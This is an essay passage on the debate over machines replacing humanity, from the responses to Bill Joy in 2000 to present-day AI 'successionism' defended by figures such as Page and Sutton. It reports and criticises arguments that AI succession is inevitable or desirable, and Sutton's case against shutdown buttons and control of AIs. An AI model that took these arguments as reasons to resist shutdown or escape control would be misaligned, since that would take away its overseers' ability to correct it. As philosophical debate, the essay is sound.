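He began by attributing the unease about new technology to "a fear of change". People know how to live as they are, he said, and don't know what they will become. This may be true of many people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because someone who fears change can also be right that this change might kill them.

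Moravec then turned to terrorism. Alfred Nobel must have had the same worry about dynamite, he said, and dynamite in a sense copies itself, because books pass on the knowledge of how to make it. This has led to isolated incidents, and societies have developed ways to counter them. Moravec compared these to immune systems, saying that living things evolved defences only after some began to eat others. If somebody released an engineered disease, there might be "considerable damage", but the world would mobilize a thousand times as many people against it as had worked on making it.

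This is a reasonable reply to Joy's fear of a lone madman with a virus, although Joy had argued that a shield against anything that copies itself must let nothing through. It is a poor reply to the fear of robot successors, because the thousand-to-one advantage depends on attackers being few and everyone else helping the defence. Moravec expected the robots to become more numerous than people and far more intelligent, which would reverse the odds. He also said that pathogens tend to grow milder in the long run because killing off their hosts does them no good. That pressure would not apply to a robot economy that no longer needed human workers and customers.

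Moravec also said that nanotechnology might cancel out biological weapons, and that robotics could evade both, since people who had downloaded themselves into machines would have "become non-biological" and could not catch a disease. For Joy, this precaution would bring about what he feared. Joy had asked whether people who did this would still be human, and Moravec proposed it without addressing that question.

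### "Essentially zero"

Moravec agreed with Joy that the new technologies need no special materials and can be developed on a small scale. He concluded that the possibility of stopping them was "essentially zero". His other reason was competition, since a company that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of its rivals. He recalled a slogan from the late 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers were beating older American ones: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate."

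The slogan explains why a single firm cannot hold back, but not why a rule that binds every firm must fail, and competing firms obey many such rules. Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer, made a related point in a letter that *Wired* printed that summer in *Rants & Raves* (2000). If a virus killed everyone tomorrow, he wrote, biological evolution would continue but computer evolution would stop, because computers cannot yet evolve by themselves. People still do that work, so they could decide to do something else.

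Moravec's own plan for building robots is a further difficulty for him. In the same talk, he described how the Stanford Cart, a research robot, took about five hours to cross thirty metres in 1979. The next steps would be factory vehicles that ordinary workers could program, then a vacuum cleaner that mapped the house by itself, and then utility robots with arms. Each product would create a larger market, which would pay for decades of further development. A fanatic might make a virus in a basement, but robotics developed this way depends on millions of people openly buying the products. It should therefore be among the easiest of the three technologies Joy named to slow down, at least in its early stages.

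### The missing reply about children

Joy had denied that the robots would be our children in any sense. Moravec had argued for more than a decade that they would be, and this was the obvious moment to defend the idea, but he never mentioned it. He discussed Joy's warning for a few minutes and then gave the talk he had planned, which was mostly about housework.

In the talk, Moravec said that his second-generation robots would learn by conditioning. Internal modules would detect good and bad events and send signals that made the robot more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. The third generation would also model how people and other robots feel, so that it could avoid causing "negative conditioning in them". An owner could correct a robot by telling it not to do something, because the conditioning module would accept human input. Parents raise small children partly in this way,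 but they hope that the child will eventually care about other people for their own sake. Moravec did not explain how a robot would come to care in that way, or why it would remain considerate once it could alter the modules.

Kelly defended the comparison to children in Moravec's place. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he says that he likes Moravec's formulation, and argues that just as parents train their children for the day they let them go, people should instil values in robots that will let them make responsible decisions. He also thinks replacement is unlikely, because new species usually find a niche between existing ones and most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change or comets. This is a useful corrective to Moravec's story about the marsupials, although a species that could do every human job more cheaply would not be looking for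 such a niche. A few lines later, Kelly says that AIs will be closer to "artificial aliens" than to artificial humans. If that is right, it is much less clear that teaching them values would work as it does with children.

A blunter defence, *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), had appeared on a transhumanist mailing list in March. It reported Moravec's view that being succeeded by mind children is no more tragic than being succeeded by biological children. The post argued that most people would not fight "tooth and nail" to stop their own children from shoving them off the Earth prematurely, yet would fight their mind children, and suggested that "mindless genetic programming" might be the reason. But parents would resist biological children who tried to do this, and they accept being succeeded by them because children ordinarily wait until their parents die.

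Moravec seems never to have written a full reply to Joy. *Wired* printed letters from 85 readers, according to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post whose author was disappointed that most of the letters were favourable. None was from Moravec. His home page, *Hans Moravec*, highlights two articles from 2000, but neither is a reply to Joy. At a conference at Carnegie Mellon in October 2000, he talked about the history of robots and promised home robots by 2010.

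Moravec did give a short answer to a reporter. In a news story circulating by 7 April, Wired (2000) quoted him as saying that people would turn into robots and that this was both inevitable and desirable. Joy replied that moral choices need not be subject to Darwinism, which is close to the crabgrass argument. This exchange comes closer to the real disagreement than anything in Moravec's talk. Moravec had told Robot Books why he would welcome successors that surpassed us, but he did not use that reason against Joy.

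Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, was more willing to say it in public. "If we are one day to be transcended by machines, so be it," he wrote to Wired, and he assured Joy that his grandchildren, "whoever or whatever they are", would probably think the future was fine. No doubt they would, but their contentment would not show that the people they replaced had lost nothing.

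### Promise and peril

Kurzweil published a full reply, *Promise and Peril*, in *Interactive Week* in October 2000. Much of it agrees with Joy. He accepted that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He took some credit for alerting Joy to such dangers, and said that in public discussions he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. He thought these sceptics wrongly assumed that progress would continue at its present rate. He expected the twenty-first century to bring as much change as 20,000 years at that rate.

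Kurzweil rejected the broad remedy he attributed to Joy, which was to halt whole fields such as nanotechnology. He had three main objections. Giving up a field would abandon people with cancer and other diseases that it might cure. It would also be very hard, because nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller devices, and many unconnected projects are pursuing it for different purposes. And a ban would drive the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise to themselves.

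Kurzweil argued that the benefits and dangers of technology are closely connected, and quoted "one observer" on why nobody can keep the good parts and throw out the bad. The observer wrote that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich industrial economy. Kurzweil then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski. He had used the same device in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where it had deeply disturbed Joy.

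If Kaczynski was right that the good and bad parts of technology cannot be separated, Kurzweil's own proposal should fail as well. Under what he called fine-grained relinquishment, engineers would keep working in a field but give up particular designs within it. He took one example from the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had founded and which proposed that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own instructions for replication. Under Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

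Kurzweil could answer that fields depend on one another far more than designs do. A machine that makes medicine doesn't need to be able to survive in a forest, so we lose little by forbidding designs that can. I think this answer would be right, so his proposal is better than the argument he gave for it.

The physicist Freeman Dyson raised a precedent in his letter to Wired. In 1975 and 1976, biologists had imposed a moratorium on some of their own DNA research. Another correspondent, the computer scientist Larry Smarr, recalled that they had then agreed on rules for containment and that the field had flourished. Giving up certain experiments for a time while continuing the science is close to what Kurzweil wanted, although the biologists had a fairly good idea of which experiments worried them.

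Kurzweil used a different test case, the computer virus. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. Instead, people developed an "immune system" of defensive software, and Kurzweil estimated that the damage was much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and thought it strengthened his case. Because the viruses are rarely deadly, he argued, more people write them and others are fairly relaxed about stopping them. He expected society to respond much more vigorously to a lethal replicator.

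The response would probably be more vigorous, but that doesn't help if it comes too late. Antivirus companies generally learn about a new virus from the machines it has infected, and the owners of those machines can wipe them and restore their files. A population that has been killed can't be restored from a backup. Comparing total damage with total benefit is also a poor way to judge the risk of extinction, because the benefits could far exceed the damage every year until the year extinction happens. Kurzweil was more modest in his letter to Wired, writing that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve these problems by itself but would buy time to develop defences.

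All of Kurzweil's examples of things to give up come from nanotechnology. Near the beginning of the essay, he asks who can say whether robots more intelligent than people will stay "reliably friendly to mere humans", but he never returns to the question. He proposes no robot design that engineers should avoid. This is partly because he was defending continued development of the technology, not the replacement of people by robots. He expected people to merge with the technology, so he had no separate race of robots to make friendly.

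He repeated the argument at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he did face the question. He conceded that nothing could give absolute protection against an artificial intelligence stronger than ours. He hoped that such intelligence would grow up inside human bodies and institutions and would reflect human values because it would be us. Kurzweil thus relied on merger where Moravec had relied on descent. Kurzweil's argument would fail if machines became superhuman before people had merged with them, or if, as Moravec thought, competition went on reshaping people after they had become machines.

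### Other critics of Joy

Brown and Duguid also thought that Joy skipped steps in going from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species. Futurists, they wrote, tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once someone has taken the first step the others are trivial. Their best argument is that human intelligence is largely social. People learn to speak, think and use common sense by living among other people, and robots would remain a metaphor for society rather than a threat to it until they could do things like take a class, join a union or pass a law.

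In 2000, that was a good reason to expect slow progress. Language models have since bypassed that obstacle by learning from an enormous written record of human social life, without having a social life themselves. Robots could also displace people without being members of society. In Moravec's free-market scenario, they only have to produce things more cheaply than people do and outbid them for land and energy.

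Max More's best argument was that relinquishment would require coercion. He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that could bring them medicine, wealth and military power, and that forcing them to do so would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". The novelist Vernor Vinge added in a letter to Wired that relinquishment is probably a bad idea where enforcing it requires someone not to relinquish. If police needed superhuman machines to catch people building them, the ban would leave only the police with such machines. Kurzweil's narrower proposal is still partly open to this objection, because he wanted computer-assisted surveillance to support it. More also admitted that careless or malicious developers would refuse to follow even fine-grained rules, and concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster.

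More also opposed Moravec's view. Writing for the Extropy Institute, he called it perhaps "the most frightening available" and contrasted its "apartheid of human and machine" with Kurzweil's integration of the two. He advised humanity to embrace and extend machine intelligence, as Microsoft did with its competitors' innovations. The example was poorly suited to Joy, an executive at Sun, which was then suing Microsoft over what it had done to Sun's programming language, Java, after adopting it. The strategy works well for the stronger party, which More assumed would be humanity.

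According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), the roboticist Raj Reddy told the Carnegie Mellon conference that none of the three men's predictions would come true. His reason was that he could not see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities, though companies now spend far more than that on AI every year.

### What Joy said afterwards

Joy also took part in the Carnegie Mellon conference, through a recorded interview to which the audience could type questions. "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" he asked, and repeated his call for checks on dangerous technologies. He compared their spread to everyone keeping a nuclear weapon in the garage for when they have a bad day. He doubted that people would listen. In April, he had told Wired that the only thing in our favour was that the danger lay in the future,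 but that people are not very good at reacting to things that haven't happened yet.

The argument then became more political. In March 2001, George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy in *The American Spectator*. Joy had first heard Kurzweil's ideas at Gilder's conference. According to the Foresight Institute's *Issues raised by Bill Joy still being debated*, the summary accompanying the article said that Joy wanted "to call the police" on science. Kurzweil wrote a long response explaining where he agreed and disagreed with both sides.

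In 2005, Kurzweil and Joy together wrote *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion piece for The New York Times. They objected to the US government's decision to put the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a public database. The virus had killed about 50 million people, and scientists had reconstructed it. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called for international agreements among scientific organizations to limit such disclosures, and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological threats, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication*.

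Joy and Kurzweil had each moved partway towards the other's position. Joy, who had dismissed shields in 2000, was now asking for a very large shield, and Kurzweil was asking scientists to withhold knowledge, not just to avoid certain designs. They could agree because nobody wants a pandemic and because a genome is a specific piece of information that someone can decide not to publish.

### Where they parted

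None of this settled the dispute about robots. All three men expected machines to surpass human intelligence within a few decades. Joy and Kurzweil differed over how much technology to give up, but neither ever said what would be forbidden in robotics. Moravec thought the question pointless because nobody could stop the development of these machines, although his plans for taming robot companies assumed that people could steer it.

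The three disagreed most about whether it would be bad for robots to replace people. Joy thought it would be, even if it happened peacefully. Moravec thought it would be a success, and Kurzweil expected that it would never quite happen, because the people and the robots would be the same. Kurzweil did not indicate in *Promise and Peril* whether he would side with Joy or Moravec if he were wrong and the machines went on without us.

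## The dispute among AI researchers since 2015

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, took a side more readily than Kurzweil. In 2015, at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration, he called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Scott Alexander retells the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's description of Page's view, which is that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. This is close to Moravec's position, but it doesn't include Moravec's pensions for humans.

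Richard Sutton has made the case repeatedly since then. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In 2023 he gave a talk called "AI succession" at a conference in Shanghai. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes Sutton as saying that AIs would "displace us from existence" and that people ought to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* also attributes the first phrase to him.

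The words are Moravec's and, apart from a "could" that has become "would", match the synopsis of *Robot*, which he had published more than twenty years earlier. Sutton had also used one of Moravec's charts of computer power in the slides for an older lecture, *Creating Human-level AI*. Critics who quote the passage against Sutton have not noticed that it comes from Moravec.

By 2026 the old name "mind children" was back in use too. Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), published in The Guardian that May, opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. His reason was that people could upload their minds instead, though an upload of oneself is not a child.

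Sigal Samuel met people with similar hopes at a symposium in New York in September 2025, which she described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The symposium was about the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The organizer, a market researcher named Dan Faggella, had drawn guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Samuel calls people with these hopes successionists. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, and some who now hold it build the world's most advanced AI systems.

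### Whether the machines would be our children

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defends something close to Moravec's idea of inheritance. AI systems learn from what people have written, and firms build them to do jobs in a human society, so he expects them to take on many human habits and values. He adds that our biological descendants would also drift from our values, so much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. A researcher at a major AI company gave Vox a cruder version over drinks. He said that because AIs had been trained on human text, the human spirit would live on even if no humans did.

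Language models make this more plausible than it was in 2000. Sutton also calls AIs our offspring, but his technical views count against it. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that large language models only mimic people, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake these models. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a Go-playing program that improved on its predecessor by using no human knowledge.

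Moravec expected his machines to inherit our culture instead of our genes. A machine that learned everything from its own experience would inherit neither. Sutton could reply that infants also learn by trying things and not by imitation, as he told Patel. But infants are born with human bodies, fears and affections, which come from the genes that Moravec thought we could do without. Sutton's machines would get from us only a design and whatever reward somebody chose to train them on.

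He puts little weight on resemblance because he thinks people can choose whether to regard the machines as kin. They can say that "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them", or they can be horrified. He admitted it was odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice. Patel answered that Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing it power. His example shows that kinship alone is not a reason for trust, since calling the machines our offspring would not change how they behave.

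Patel wanted people to teach AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel thought there were none, but said parents still manage to teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton more or less agreed, and added that any change should be voluntary. The practical question remains whether anyone can teach a machine values that last.

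Such teaching would be least reliable once machines redesigned themselves, the stage at which Moravec's argument was weakest. Sutton himself described a version of this danger when he told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn things and then absorb what they brought back, which could contain hidden goals that would "warp you and change you". He meant this as a problem for the AI. But if a superintelligence can't be sure of keeping its own goals when it absorbs what its copies have learned, we have less reason to expect its descendants to keep ours.

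Sutton also uses the family comparison to argue against controlling AIs at all. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether you would want a button that turned your child off for doing the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but parents live in a world with police and courts, where no single child can overpower everyone else.

In his older slides, Sutton warned more harshly that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. He defined a slave there as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. By this definition, a machine that wants to do its work is not a slave, which is what Moravec had said about his tame robots. Sutton's warning applies to people who build a machine with hostile goals and then restrain it, not to people who try to give it friendly goals. He also doesn't want every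 machine to be free. At a Toronto conference in 2023, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he excluded self-driving cars and suggested treating AIs as citizens only in some contexts.

Kurzweil had hoped to avoid the question by having humans merge with machines. Alexander thinks this won't happen by default. He notes in Astral Codex Ten that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, and nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Chess is a narrow case, and people might merge with machines for reasons other than winning. But Kurzweil's hope that the most powerful intelligence would remain human depends on merged humans keeping up with machines.

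### Whether people may prefer their own kind

Joy had no argument against humanity being replaced by machines with good values and rich inner lives. His crabgrass comparison shows that a successor isn't valuable just because it wins, but he took humanity's side without explaining what would be wrong with a successor that was valuable.

Page objected that this is a prejudice. Speciesism, a word modelled on racism, means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The view that only the quality of lives matters, and not species, can lead to drastic conclusions. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Truthdig quotes, argues that if we could make artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they could have the planet's resources.

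Standard theories of why extinction is bad don't help Joy much. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is an additional loss, for instance because it rules out the happiness and discovery that might have followed. But much of that loss disappears if the successors are happy and make discoveries. Someone who thinks a painless replacement by such machines would still be bad needs another reason.

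Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. But she objects to replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she doesn't see why she should agree to the same for the species.

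She accepts some kinds of change, such as chimps evolving into humans, with each generation giving rise to the next. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over. Even if the llamas are better than the chimps in every respect, the chimps have lost something they would not have lost by evolving into humans. She seems to accept gradual improvement if each generation endorses the next.

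One objection is that biology also gives people a taste for hurting their rivals, and nobody thinks that makes it right. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible, makes a related point. Truthdig quotes him as saying that people favour their family, then their tribe, then their nation and then "team human", and that backing only your own team doesn't guarantee that it wins. That is true, but people don't usually abandon their families because they might lose.

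The difficulty about rivals is more serious, and I think partiality can be defended against it only in a limited form. Loving your children more than other people's lets you spend your evenings with them, but it doesn't let you steal another child's dinner. Similarly, preferring humans can justify declining to build our replacements, though it could not justify cruelty to digital minds that already exist. Page's charge of speciesism would be fair against someone who defended such cruelty, but it is much less fair against someone who would rather not create the successors at all, since beings that never exist have no complaint.

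Alexander tries not to rely on partiality toward humans. He asks what we would do if an alien fleet were coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens might be conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He bases these judgments on rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force.

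The alien fleet would violate these rights, but Moravec's free-market robots would starve people out without breaking a law or stealing anything, so the rights offer little basis for objecting to them. A defender of Alexander's position would have to add a right to subsistence or rely on Panickssery's preference for humans.

Alexander also says he would want a successor to be conscious, to consist of distinct individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy. He doubts that any of these traits would come automatically. Music, for example, may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimization for some goal might remove it. He thus adds to the crabgrass argument an account of what would make a successor worth having, which Joy left out.

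Samuel questions the idea of judging from outside. Value "isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point", she writes in Vox, because it is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Moravec had said much the same when asked whether humanity would have failed, but had then judged it by his own standards. Samuel's point doesn't show that those standards are wrong, only that they have no authority over people who don't share them. She also rejects the simplest humanist answer, which is to keep people as they are, because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed the shape of our jaws. Panickssery's test, whether each generation endorses the next, might tell us which changes to welcome, though parents have often disapproved of how their children turned out.

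*A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* is aimed at people who claim to have no partiality, represented by an imaginary Gavin who cares about value on a cosmic scale and not about who enjoys it. It appeals to the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last longer. Humanity comes from a process that has kept improving since the primordial soup, while an AI that destroyed us would have a much shorter record of improving itself and so would be more likely to stagnate or perish. This argument has some force as a reason for caution, but the same rule would make bacteria a safer choice than either humans or AI.

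### Whether anyone could stop it

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: no government or shared point of view decides how the world is run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four steps. Sutton counts "augmented humans" as possible successors, so either Kurzweil's future or Moravec's would satisfy him.

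Sutton had been a little less sure in his older slides, where he put the chance that human-level AI would ever arrive at about 90 percent. He thought a ban was unlikely to succeed because the technology was too valuable and there were "too many independent actors". This is Moravec's argument from competition again, and it depends mostly on the first of the four steps. But countries can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on how to run the world. The countries that signed the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on little else, although the Soviet Union then violated it.

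The last step also needs care, because machines could gain power without eliminating everyone else. Hanson points out that bacteria survived the arrival of complex life. They can live on almost nothing, and many of them live inside animals. Moravec's marsupials mostly died out when the placental mammals arrived, because they needed the same food and territory. People need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, so we look more like the marsupials, unless the machines come to need us or choose to leave us enough of the Earth. Even if we survived as the bacteria have, machines would still have become our successors.

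Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, offered a different reassurance in Toronto, where Rifat reports him saying there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo and the great auk are counterexamples. People wiped out both without any general plan to do so, and Moravec expected market competition to wipe out humans in the same way.

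In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton called AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and urged people to avoid centralized control based on fear. The forecast and the advice are hard to reconcile, because if nothing could stop this step, there would be little need to argue against trying. Sutton could reply that failed attempts at control do damage of their own, as his remarks about slavery suggest. But that would mean the future is open enough for people's decisions to matter, and for them to decide badly.

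### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has asked why successionism attracts people whether or not it is true. He argues that ideas compete for believers, and that this one appeals to people who build AI but also think it might end humanity. A story in which the end of humanity is noble, natural or unavoidable relieves their discomfort without requiring them to change jobs, so people remember it and pass it on. Moravec's version presents that end as all three, with its proud parents, its marsupials and its mosquitoes pushing at a boulder. Weizenbaum had complained that such pictures make the end of humanity bearable, and Kulveit explains why people would want them.

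The reply is that people can believe something because it comforts them and still be right. Kulveit's account doesn't affect the arguments about kinship and partiality. But it does weaken one kind of evidence, because if successionism appeals especially to people who build AI, the fact that many of them believe it is a poor reason for anyone else to believe it.

The same caution applies to the other side. Sutton said in Shanghai in September 2025 that fear of AI was exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some people surely benefit from that fear, but it may still be justified.
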